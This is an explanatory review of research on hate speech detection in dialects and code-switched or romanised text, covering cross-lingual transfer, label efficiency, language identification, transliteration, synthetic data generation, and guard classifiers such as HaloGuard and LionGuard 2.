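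*Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2025) adapts two Spanish models, BETO and RoBERTuito, to the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay. The researchers continued pre-training both models on about five million tweets replying to Argentine news outlets, then fine-tuned them on 36,420 labelled comments. BETO improved on all four types of hate speech studied, with F1 rising from 0.37 to 0.42 for hate against women and from 0.70 to 0.74 for racism. RoBERTuito gained about two points on average, compared with BETO's five, and got slightly worse on hate against women.

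Unlike BETO, RoBERTuito was originally pre-trained on Spanish tweets, so some of BETO's gain may have come from learning how people write on Twitter rather than how they write in Argentina. Both models also had tens of thousands of labelled dialect comments, far more than most dialects have, so the experiment doesn't show how much continued pre-training helps when labels are scarce.

Developers can also have the transferred classifier label unlabelled text, then train a new classifier on those pseudo-labels. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) describes an earlier study by Bigoulaeva and colleagues in which this method improved substantially on zero-shot transfer from English to German. But the pseudo-labels include the first classifier's mistakes. If it misses a local slur in every text, the new classifier will learn to treat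 the slur as harmless.

### Adding a few labelled dialect texts

The standard reference on how many labels a developer needs is *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned models on between 10 and 2,000 labelled texts in five languages, drawing ten random samples of each size. They also tried fine-tuning a multilingual model on 20,000 English texts first. The table gives the models' macro F1 without and with that English step. The English dataset used for these results contains texts that annotators wrote to be difficult for classifiers.

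| Language | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.48 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.77 |

English labels help most when the target language has only 20 labels, and add almost nothing when it has 2,000. The researchers summarised the diminishing returns from adding labels with the formula F1 = a + b × ln(N), where N is the number of labels, so each doubling of N adds b × ln(2). For a Spanish-only model, b was 0.079, so each doubling added about 5.5 F1 points.

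The gain from adding labels shrinks even faster than the formula implies. Under the formula, going from 20 to 200 labels would help as much as going from 200 to 2,000, because both multiply N by ten. But the Spanish-only model gained 22 points from the first increase and 12 from the second, and an Italian-only model gained 33 and then 6.

Adding more labels from a narrow source can also make a classifier worse on other texts. The Arabic training tweets came from a search for words connected with conflict between Islamic sects. With the English step included, going from 20 to 2,000 of these labels raised macro F1 on similar tweets from 0.52 to 0.70. The same increase lowered macro F1 from 0.60 to 0.31 on the Arabic part of Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 test cases per language covering seven target groups. The classifier labelled almost everything harmless. A developer who collects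 dialect texts by searching for a handful of known slurs risks the same result, and a test set collected in the same way won't reveal it.

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tried to make better use of a small number of labels in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*. They built a pool of about 266,000 labelled texts in several languages. For each labelled text in the target language, they found the texts in the pool with the most similar vectors and added them, with their labels, to the training data. With 20 Arabic labels, macro F1 was 51.7 without borrowed texts, 63.2 with 200 of them, and 60.5 with fine-tuning on English first, as Röttger and colleagues had done. With 2,000 Arabic labels, the three scores were 66.9, 69.8 and 67.1.

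Averaged over all sample sizes, the best version of this method beat the English-first approach in six of eight languages, but by less than 1.5 points each time, and did worse in Spanish and Turkish. Nothing worked well in French, where even 2,000 labels gave a macro F1 of only 52 and no method averaged more than 55. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough for some datasets but are clearly not enough for others.

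The choice of texts for the first round of training also matters. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, started from models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In five languages this worked much better than fine-tuning directly on a few labelled examples, but it beat training first on English hate speech data only when the English texts were of a different kind from the test texts. If a dialect classifier will moderate social media, labelled social media posts in the standard language are probably a better start than labelled news comments.

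All these label counts cover only training. Röttger and colleagues usually set aside another 500 labelled texts for tuning and 2,000 for testing, and Ghorbanpour and colleagues did much the same. A developer with 300 native-speaker labels in total can't do that. Training on 200 would leave 100 for the audit sample, and if a fifth of those are harmful, the false negative rate would be estimated from only 20 texts. Since the English-first models gained only 4 to 14 points when training labels increased from 20 to 200, it may well be better to train on a few dozen and keep the rest for the audit.

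### Whether a strong multilingual model makes dialect data unnecessary

Language models have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, and a developer may reasonably wonder whether dialect data is still worth collecting. The argument that it isn't rests on three premises:

1. The model already represents the dialect, because its pre-training text contained enough of it.
2. People express harm in the dialect in much the same way as in the standard language.
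3. Improvements in the standard language carry over to the dialect.

Bansal and Mishra provide the best direct support for the conclusion. They compared a model trained on Hindi with models trained on two less-resourced languages, Sindhi and Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi model had an average F1 of 86.1 and the Sindhi model 85.6. On Assamese, the Hindi model scored 83.9 and the Assamese model 84.7. Training on the target language instead of Hindi therefore made almost no difference. But all three training sets were translated from English, so the experiment shows only that one translation was about as good as another. It didn't test what native speakers' own texts and labels would have added.

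Models cover many more dialects than they used to. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a guard model from another developer, as supporting up to 119 languages and dialects, but that count doesn't show how much text in each dialect the model learned from. A dialect is especially easy to miss within a larger language because the same word can mean different things in each. In Spain "trola" means a lie, but in Argentina it is a slur for a woman, and its masculine form is a slur for a gay man. "Yegua" means a mare in Spain and is an insult to a woman in Argentina. Both meanings of a word share the same subwords, so a model can tell them apart by context only if its pre-training text contained enough Argentine examples. The gains from continued pre-training suggest that BETO's pre-training text had too few.

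However, Pérez and colleagues also found that their classifiers did at least as well on comments containing Argentine regional expressions as on comments in general. This is some evidence that the classifiers can handle such expressions, but 16% of the comments containing them were hateful, against 9% overall, and F1 rises with prevalence even if the error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 40% has an F1 of 0.67 at 9% prevalence and 0.70 at 16%. The classifiers could therefore have been slightly worse at classifying comments with regional expressions and still have had a higher F1.

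The premise that people express harm alike is largely true of the crudest abuse. Bokaei and colleagues found that a model trained on Persian recognised "Vous pouvez crever sale race" ("You can die, filthy race") as hateful, although Persian and French transferred poorly overall. Models seem able to recognise death wishes and open contempt across almost any pair of languages, but not allusions and sarcasm. A Spanish-trained model caught crude insults to feminists in Chinese but missed a remark that blamed the Yang family for ruining an emperor's reputation, a historical way of belittling women. A Korean-trained model did much better on such remarks. The Urdu-trained model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali-trained one caught. These examples, which the researchers picked out by reading, don't show how often the models erred. They do fit the earlier research summarised in *Comparison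 of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, which named differences in slurs, target groups and indirect hatred as the main obstacle to zero-shot transfer.

A dialect is closer to its standard language than Bengali is to Urdu, so the premise should hold better for dialects. But the remaining differences are harder to notice. A developer will soon find out if a classifier fails on nearly everything in an unfamiliar script, whereas a classifier that labels most Argentine Spanish correctly but misses "yegua" will look fine in a casual check.

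In the CREST results, improvements in English carried over to other languages on tests translated from English. The larger version beat the smaller one by 2.6 points in English and by an average of 3.3 points in the 11 languages without labelled training data, and scores did not fall in any of the 11. But the larger version scored 12.6 points lower than the smaller one on Cultural Kaleidoscope, the test closest to what local people actually find harmful.

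In other experiments, the languages that most needed improvement tended not to benefit. Pooling 14 datasets improved results for Spanish but worsened them for Malay, and fine-tuning a translation model mainly helped languages that already had good translation. Most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards, so newer and larger models may well do better. But a higher score in standard Arabic is weak evidence of a lower error rate in Moroccan Arabic. The only way to measure that error rate is to have Moroccan speakers label some texts and compare the classifier's output with their labels.

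## Code-switched and romanised text

A classifier can make more mistakes on text that mixes two languages than on either language alone, so one that works on Moroccan Arabic and on French may not work as well on messages that mix them. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) ran a hate speech classifier on 3,017 texts, each in three versions: English, Tamil, and a mixture of the two. It flagged 6.9% of the harmless texts in English, 6.0% in Tamil and 10.4% in the mixture.

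### Switching, borrowing and romanisation

If a message has one sentence in Tamil and the next in English, a program can split it and classify each sentence separately. It can't do that when the switch falls within a sentence, because neither part means much alone. In such sentences, one language often supplies the grammar and the other only some of the words. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, call the first the matrix language and the second the embedded language.

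A borrowed word has become part of the language that took it in, so people may use it without speaking the language it came from. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) gives the French example "il a switché" ("he switched"), in which an English verb has a French ending. The line between borrowing and code-switching is blurry, and linguists could reasonably disagree about whether that sentence contains one language or two.

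Romanisation changes the script but not the language. "Aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"), an example from *The Invisible Gap* (2026), is entirely Hindi, written in Latin letters. In some places romanised text is the norm. In *Script Gap* (2025), Khullar, Desai and colleagues found that 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal health organisation were in Latin letters.

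### A harmless sentence that gets flagged

"Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa" means roughly "there is no problem with being a Muslim". The system that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested sent the English version to a human reviewer but flagged the mixed version outright. (They romanised or shortened some examples for print, so the classifier may have received a slightly different form.)

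Many moderation systems start with language identification, in which a program guesses the language of a text so that the system can choose a classifier or translator. Most of these programs were trained on single-language sentences and return one label. For mixed text, this is often just the dominant language (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024, *MaskLID*). If the label is "Tamil", the sentence may go to a classifier trained on Tamil script, whose training data doesn't include these spellings. If it is "English", the sentence goes to a classifier that recognises only "Muslim" and "problem".

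The tokeniser, the program that splits text into subwords, causes more trouble. English words average about 1.3 subwords each in the tokeniser of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), so most stay whole. "Iruppathil" ("in being") is unlikely to be in the tokeniser's vocabulary and might be split into "ir", "up", "path" and "il", while "illa" might become "ill" and "a". Someone else might spell "iruppathil" as "irupadhil", which would split differently, so what a model learned from one spelling may not help with the other.

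That leaves "Muslim" and "problem", which an English-trained classifier has probably seen together in hateful texts. The word that reverses the meaning, "illa" ("there isn't"), is Tamil. This would explain the flag, although the researchers didn't test which words caused it.

Some words also exist in both languages with different meanings. Kargaran and colleagues give the example of a Turkish-English sentence containing "heard it at boğaziçi" (Boğaziçi is a university in Istanbul). In Turkish, "at" means "horse", and "it" means "dog" and is also used as an insult. A classifier that treats the whole sentence as Turkish could mistake the English pronoun "it" for abuse.

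The system in the Tamil experiment used two thresholds that the researchers had set using English text. It allowed texts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human reviewers. The share sent for review rose from 13.8% in English to 29.7% in the mixture and 63.7% in Tamil. The system allowed fewer hateful texts in the mixture (1.1%, against 4.0% in English), mostly because it sent them to review instead. Changing the wording from English to the mixture changed the decision for 26.5% of the texts. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Another classifier's false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 43.6%.

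Language models generated the original English texts, and a program then produced the mixed versions, so none of this mixed text came from real users.

### Finding more than one language

Language identifiers trained on sentences are poor at labelling the individual words in code-switched text. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID, a widely used identifier, gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.31 for single words. It also labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

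Kargaran and colleagues' method, MaskLID, identifies the dominant language in a text, removes the words that fit that language, and runs the language identifier again on the rest. In the Turkish example, the first pass removes most of the Turkish words, and the second labels the remainder English. The method fails when the first pass leaves too few words to identify the second language.

Radoła and colleagues retrained the identifier on single words as well as sentences, and replaced the repeated passes with a single calculation over the whole sentence. The calculation assigns each word at most one language and looks for the assignment with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each language used. The identifier named exactly the right languages for 54% of mixed sentences, up from 30%, and for 88% of single-language sentences, up from 76%. A version without the penalty got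 67% of mixed sentences right but only 4% of single-language sentences, because it found a second language in almost every sentence.

The new method took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, ten to twenty times as long as MaskLID. That speed may be acceptable for collecting training text but probably not for screening every post on a large platform. The researchers also expect less regular romanisation, such as Arabic in Latin letters, to be harder.

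Adding native-script text to the training data can hurt performance. *EnTaCs* (2026) trained XLM-R to label each word of romanised Tamil-English text. The model did worse when the training data also included text in Tamil script, probably because it learned to recognise Tamil by its letters.

### Normalising spelling and restoring the native script

One of the WhatsApp messages reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer was asking what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The usual romanised spellings would be "karna" (to do) and "chahiye" (should). Spelling normalisation replaces such variants with one agreed form, using a word list or a trained model. A word list is easy to build and inspect, but someone has to keep it current. Normalisation can also change the meaning. Hindi speakers often write "baad" ("after") as "bad", so a program that changes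 every "bad" to "baad" will also replace the English word "bad" where it expresses criticism. A program may also replace a new slur with a harmless word that has a similar spelling.

Transliteration goes further and converts romanised text back into its native script, in which a model may process the language better. Khullar and colleagues tested this on a medical task in which models sorted messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. When GPT-4o converted the romanised messages first, its own F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and the open model Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating the messages into English raised the scores slightly less, to 78.9 and 77.1.

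False positives were also more common on romanised medical messages. On average, four leading models labelled 7.4% of romanised non-emergencies as emergencies, compared with 3.8% of those in native script. The two groups contained different messages, so content may explain part of the gap. To control for this, the researchers translated 453 medical prompts into both scripts, and F1 was still 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. The first test used only messages from real users and the second used machine-made text, so they have different weaknesses. Together they are fairly good evidence that the script itself causes errors, though neither measured harm classification.

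Gupta and colleagues recommend the opposite conversion, from native script into Latin letters, because tokenisers often split non-Latin scripts badly. They rely on a 2024 experiment with older models. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) found that romanisation made current models worse at translating five Bangla dialects. The paper attributes this partly to lost information, because romanised spelling merges sounds that Bangla script keeps apart.

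Romanisation hurt classification less. When models classified Bangla texts as subjective or not, without seeing any examples, romanisation lowered the F1 of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 69.6 to 67.0 and slightly improved the results of the two weakest models. The paper's figures for the same task with examples are hard to trust, because precision, recall and F1 all fall by exactly 2.0 points for all seven models. The WhatsApp experiment is better evidence, and it supports restoring the native script.

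A converter that works letter by letter can't restore a distinction that the spelling has dropped. A language model can often infer it from the rest of the sentence, but running one on every message adds cost and delay. Smaller trained converters need many examples. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) presents 2.7 million pairs of romanised and native-script text, but few dialects have anything comparable. The converter also has to leave English words unchanged, which again requires identifying the language of each word.

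### Character-level features and training on mixed text

A classifier can instead use short sequences of letters as its features. "Krna" and "karna" share the sequences "rn", "na" and "rna", so they get similar vectors even if the classifier has seen only one of them. This takes little compute and needs no conversion, and the language identifiers above already work this way. But a harmless word that differs from a slur by one letter will share most of the slur's features, despite having a different meaning.

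Developers of a language model can also extend its tokeniser. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding 32,000 subwords to an existing list of 131,072, using text in eight Indian languages, some of it romanised. The developers kept the old list because a new one would have broken the mapping the model had already learned. The model still has to learn vectors for the new subwords, which takes more pre-training than most builders of dialect classifiers can do.

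Training on mixed text is the most direct remedy. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing decisions rather than harm, includes 156 romanised and mixed items. A multilingual model got 79.5% of them right, but only 73% of those in romanised Arabic. The best fine-tuned models got 96.2%. One of these, an English model, scored only 73.6% on native-script text. A high score on mixed text therefore doesn't show that a model works well in the languages involved, and the two kinds of text need separate tests.

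Gupta and colleagues also describe a form of pre-training that hides words next to the points where the language switches, so that the model is trained more on predicting across them. Any such training needs mixed text, and a harm classifier also needs labels on that text. *Creating and Evaluating Code-Mixed Nepali-English and Telugu-English Datasets for Abusive Language Detection* (2025) provides 5,000 hand-labelled comments in Nepali-English and 2,000 in Telugu-English. Most language pairs have less data, so researchers often generate mixed text instead.

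### Generating mixed text

Linguists have proposed rules about where speakers switch languages, and programs can use them to reject unlikely sentences. The equivalence constraint allows a switch only where the word order of both languages matches. English speakers put "white" before "house", while Spanish speakers put "blanca" after "casa", so the constraint forbids a switch between the adjective and the noun. The free-morpheme constraint forbids a switch between a root and an ending that cannot stand alone. A strict reading excludes "problem-um" and "switché" unless they count as borrowings. Tamil speakers very often add Tamil endings to English nouns, so a generator that enforced this constraint strictly would leave out much of what people write.

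One method that needs few resources takes a sentence and its translation, matches their words, and swaps some of them at permitted points. Newer methods prompt a language model. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mix English trivia questions with 12 other languages, under four sets of instructions. Fluent speakers, nearly all of them native, then rated 100 questions for each language pair from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

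| Instruction | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch at random | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 |

Raters disliked sentences that combined two grammars, such as Spanish-English questions beginning "In which año did". But the question-answering models scored slightly higher on the version with English grammar, which raters found least natural (an average F1 of 14.9, against 14.4 with the other language's grammar). Testing on such sentences could therefore slightly overestimate a model's performance on what speakers actually write.

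Most languages had only one rater, so the ratings for any single language are weak evidence. Naturalness ratings may also not reflect how people type. The Hindi rater gave the best version 4.93 in native script and 4.54 in Latin letters, even though informal Hindi-English text is mostly in Latin letters. It would help to ask raters whether they would expect to see a sentence in a chat, as well as whether it reads well.

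Winata and colleagues criticise an earlier generator, CodeMixBench, for mostly replacing single words without regard to grammar. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues based their Tamil-English texts on CodeMixBench's method, so some of their extra false positives may come from sentences that no Tamil speaker would write.

### Hindi-English posts from Koo

In *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025) built IndoHateMix from 11,725 real posts and comments on the Indian social network Koo. They searched for words such as "Khalistan" and "Election" to find accounts likely to post hate, then looked for more such accounts among their followers. Three annotators labelled the texts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.685, discussed the ambiguous ones, and judged 38% of the texts hateful.

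The researchers used 70% of the texts for training and 20% for testing. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.82. mBERT, an older and much smaller multilingual model, reached 73% and 0.77. GPT-4o-mini, which they did not fine-tune, reached 76% and 0.72.

They also report that Llama fine-tuned on a random tenth of the data beat mBERT trained on all of it, averaged over five runs. This is plausible because a larger model is pretrained on far more text. But a tenth of this dataset is roughly 800 to 1,200 labelled texts, depending on whether they sampled from the training split or the whole dataset. A developer with 300 native-speaker labels can't assume the same result.

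It is also unclear how much of the result concerns mixed text. All the posts came from real users, but Singh and colleagues don't report what share of them mix languages, and two of their four examples are entirely in English. The annotators labelled one of these two hateful. It criticises party leaders with the remark that "a clever enemy is much better than a stupid friend", which many platforms would allow. A model can score well on such labels by learning to flag political criticism, which would cause false positives under a narrower policy.

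### Mixed comments from Ethiopia

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, compared mixed text with plain English more directly. They collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who are often targets of abuse. The test has 1,000 comments, half of them hateful, in each of five categories: Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna, plain English, and English mixed with one of the other three languages, most often Amharic. All the mixed comments came from real users.

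The researchers gave each model a definition of hate speech and six labelled examples, without fine-tuning. The error rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Model | False positive rate, English | False negative rate, English | False positive rate, mixed | False negative rate, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.8% | 13.6% | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 13.0% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 60.2% |
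| LLaMA 3-8B | 41.2% | 2.8% | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 0.4% | 78.8% | 6.6% |

On mixed text, GPT-4o missed most of the hateful comments, while Mistral-7B flagged most of the harmless ones. Mistral-7B still had the highest F1, 68.6, but flagging every comment would have scored 66.7. GPT-4o missed 78.6% of the hateful Amharic comments and an even larger share of the hateful mixed ones. However, it distinguished hateful from harmless comments slightly better on mixed text than on Amharic, where it flagged 20.6% of the harmless comments, nearly the same share as of the hateful ones.

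The mixed comments are not versions of the English ones, so they may simply have been harder to judge. The reference labels are also uncertain. The researchers relied on agreement figures from an earlier study, which gave kappas of 0.32 to 0.46 for English and Amharic but no figure for mixed text. Those kappas are low partly because annotators had to agree on the target, type and style of the abuse at once. The models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Other researchers can't test this on the same comments, because the platforms' terms prevent Ibrahim and colleagues from sharing them.

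## Synthetic training text in the dialect

A developer who can't find enough labelled dialect text can generate more with a language model, which can produce thousands of labelled insults, threats and harmless complaints in a day. But a classifier trained on this text learns the model's version of the dialect and of harm, including any errors in either.

### Translation, rewriting, description and pairs

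Translation turns labelled texts from another language into the dialect and keeps their labels (see the section on transfer). In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) tried to make the translations more local. They took 3,000 hateful English posts, replaced names, groups and slurs with placeholders, and machine-translated the posts. They then filled the placeholders from lists of local names and terms compiled by native speakers. One English post used an antisemitic slur for someone who "keeps showing up on my timeline". The Hindi version insults Bhagat Singh, an Indian independence fighter whom the British executed in 1931, for showing up there. The name is local, but it seems unlikely that anyone would write the post.

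Rewriting starts with a real post in the dialect and changes it. A program can delete or swap a few words, or a language model can turn a forum comment into a question for a chatbot. The result keeps some of the speaker's own wording, but the developer needs real posts to start from.

A language model can also write texts from a description of the harm, the target and the tone. In *ToxiCraft*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a model list what made real English posts harmful, then write new ones with randomly chosen settings for swearing, irony, country and year. *PersonaHate* (2026) bases its descriptions on imagined users, because people with lasting hateful attitudes write much of the hate speech on real platforms. Generating texts from descriptions can work without any dialect posts, but only if the model can already write the dialect well.

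Any of these methods can produce pairs of texts that share a topic and most of their sensitive words but differ in whether they are harmful. For Singlish, one pair might be a student's complaint about wanting to "jump down MRT track" after an exam and a message from someone seriously planning to do it.

### From seed texts to a trained classifier

Most projects begin with seed texts, which are real or handwritten examples for the model to imitate. For a dialect, they also show the model how speakers spell and which slang they use. *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2025) expanded 160 handwritten Portuguese sentences about Black people and women into about 53,000 texts, and nearly every text is about one of nine groups. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting methods in 11 languages.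 Showing the model examples in the target language and having it revise its output worked especially well, and in some settings the resulting classifiers came within 5% of those trained on real data. Seeds should never come from the audit sample, because the classifier would then train on imitations of its own test texts.

The prompt specifies the label, the target and the style. If the prompt is too general, the model tends to repeat the same few sentences. Brito and colleagues used 26 templates for different kinds of argument, such as playing down a group's problems or acknowledging them, and varied the requested length at random.

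The next step is to generate more text than the classifier needs and discard the worst. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, had models write 100,000 English posts to keep about 30,000. They trained a classifier on 1,000 real posts and kept only the synthetic posts that it gave the same label as the prompt. This filter removes many mislabelled posts, but also correctly labelled ones that the classifier misjudges, which are the ones it could learn most from. In a dialect, it would discard a threat that depends on slang the classifier doesn't recognise.

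Removing exact duplicates is easy. To find near-duplicates, developers convert each text into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and drop one of any two texts whose embeddings are very close. Some models also produce repetitive text, especially in languages they handle poorly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a guard model, reports repetition in more than 27% of one model's Yoruba output. HaloGuard's developers now drop any translation of eight or more words in which fewer than 40% of the words are distinct.

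Native speakers then check a sample, ideally without seeing the intended labels. Three Portuguese speakers checked 5,208 of the texts that Brito and colleagues generated, and changed about 6% of the toxic and non-toxic labels. Speakers can also judge whether the texts are realistic. Two annotators checked 1,120 of Casula and Tonelli's filtered posts and found 89% of those from the best set-up realistic. Four other set-ups had produced only nonsense.

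Finally, the developer trains the classifier, usually on a mixture of synthetic and real text. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) found in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* that classifiers quickly overfit synthetic text, learning its quirks instead of the task. Some training runs ended up worse than guessing. It is therefore worth training several times with different settings and comparing the results on real text.

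### Softened insults, refusals and wrong labels

Language models often tone down abuse when they translate it. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini translate Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil for *LIONGUARD 2*. After reading some of the results, they suspected that the model was losing the toxicity or missing the context. If a softened text keeps its "harmful" label, the classifier learns to flag mild remarks. An insult can also lose its meaning even when its words are translated accurately. Brito and colleagues cite the American stereotype about Black people and watermelon, which doesn't carry over into Portuguese.

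A model may also refuse to write or translate abuse, and the refusal can end up in the training data. HaloGuard's pipeline stored a Swahili refusal as a harmless text because its filter only looked for English phrases. The revised filter compares the embedding of each output with those of 16 typical refusals and drops any output with a similarity above 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold is well clear of both ranges. Dropping refusals still leaves the data short of the worst abuse, which models presumably refuse most often.

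Stereotyped dialect, which is standard language with a few well-known dialect words added, is a harder fault to detect. Tan and colleagues' prompt for rewriting comments includes the example answer "where can I find the best makan spots in Singapore, leh?" ("Makan" means to eat, and "leh" is a particle that often ends Singlish sentences.) A language model that imitates this example too closely will write a lot of "makan" and "leh" and little of the slang that speakers use to insult each other.

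*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) tested synthetic text in five Korean dialects, though not for harm classification. Han's program turned standard Korean into dialect by substituting words and endings from a list taken from real conversations. A language model trained on 26,600 synthetic examples correctly named a sentence's region 74.6% of the time, up from 24.7% before training and close to the 79.4% of a model trained on 8,600 real examples. But it was much worse at understanding dialect, translating 11.6% of the dialect sentences into standard Korean exactly, compared with 24.7% for the model trained on real examples.

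Han then withheld a fifth of the dialect forms from the program and measured how much the trained model used those forms in its own writing. When the program had all the forms, training on its output achieved 91.8% of the gain from real data. When it lacked the forms being measured, the figure was 8.1%, so the model had learned very few forms that the program lacked. A harm classifier trained on this kind of text would probably recognise only the slurs that the developer thought of.

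Tidy phrasing can also reveal the label. Language models write tidier sentences than most people type, so if the harmful texts are synthetic and the harmless ones are real, a classifier can label most of its training data correctly by checking for tidiness. HaloGuard's developers had a similar problem with scripts. For an early version, they translated only the harmful texts, and the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, rating even the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

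The same could easily happen with a dialect. Harmful dialect posts are rare, so a developer might generate only those and take the harmless texts from the standard language. The classifier would then learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm, a bias much like the one Sap and colleagues found against African American English.

The intended label can also be wrong from the start, because the model doesn't always follow the prompt. Khullar and colleagues showed the language model BLOOM five Hindi posts labelled hateful and had it write a sixth. In their printed example, it wrote that people like the prime minister, Narendra Modi, had made India the poorest nation in the world. The post entered the training data as hate speech, although most people would call it political criticism. Excluding set-ups that produced only nonsense, Casula and Tonelli's annotators agreed with 74% to 98%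 of the labels, depending on the model and method, but with only 36% to 72% of the intended targets. For example, a prompt for hate about age produced abuse of white men.

The remedy is to label each text by its content after generation. Native speakers can label a sample, and language models can label the rest, though the models make errors, which the next section discusses.

### HaloGuard's style anchoring and paired texts

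HaloGuard classifies a user's prompt as safe or unsafe before it reaches a chatbot. Its developers built a collection of about 1.26 million texts, most of them synthetic, around a written policy with 2,940 subcategories.

The pipeline uses style anchoring to avoid overly clean phrasing. It finds a real prompt on a related topic, and a language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart in a single step, copying the real prompt's length, tone and everyday vocabulary. For example, the words "accelerant" and "pour pattern" can appear both in a request for help with arson and in a question about how investigators detect it. Because the two prompts share keywords and style, a classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

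The developers then translate both members of each pair into other languages and apply the same disguises to both, such as role play or unusual formatting. They keep everything derived from one idea in the same data split, so that the test set never contains the counterpart of a training text. The model has to name the register of the original before translating it, so that a blunt, misspelled message doesn't become a polite sentence.

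The smaller version of HaloGuard had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and an average false negative rate of 9.5% over seven benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that no other open guard model in the comparison had a higher average F1, even though some were 30 times larger. But the developers took many of their style anchors from the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, which are also among the benchmarks, so the tests probably resemble the training data more than real traffic would. The averages also can't separate the effect of pairing from that of the detailed policy or the amount of data.

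The method wasn't designed for dialects either. The Arabic texts are in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions for Hindi rule out Latin letters. Most of the harmless twins have a respectable purpose, such as legal, historical or clinical research, whereas the messages from dialect speakers that classifiers wrongly flag are more often jokes, banter and complaints. One HaloGuard category is closer to these because it includes figurative phrases such as "kill it in the market". A few native speakers could write several dozen pairs of that kind, and a language model could then vary them.

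### LionGuard 2

LionGuard 2 is a harm classifier that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built for local English, Chinese, Malay and, to a limited extent, Tamil. Government services use it to screen text. GovTech trained it mostly on real local comments, with a small amount of synthetic text, and tested several alternatives.

Tan and colleagues collected comments from Singaporean forums and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as questions for a chatbot, because people write differently to chatbots than on forums. In an example from their prompt, "your advice is garbage" becomes "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" This changes an insult into a request for help with one, so the original label may no longer fit. Three language models labelled every text, including the rewrites, and the developers kept only the texts on which all three agreed.

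They also removed near-duplicates and cut the number of harmless texts, which improved recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The final training set had 26,207 texts, 87% of them harmless.

| Source | Texts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singaporean forum comments | 20,333 | 77.6% |
| English safety prompts (WildGuardTrain) | 2,558 | 9.8% |
| Forum comments rewritten as chatbot questions | 2,098 | 8.0% |
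| English Reddit posts, many about suicide | 924 | 3.5% |
| Titles of pornographic videos | 294 | 1.1% |

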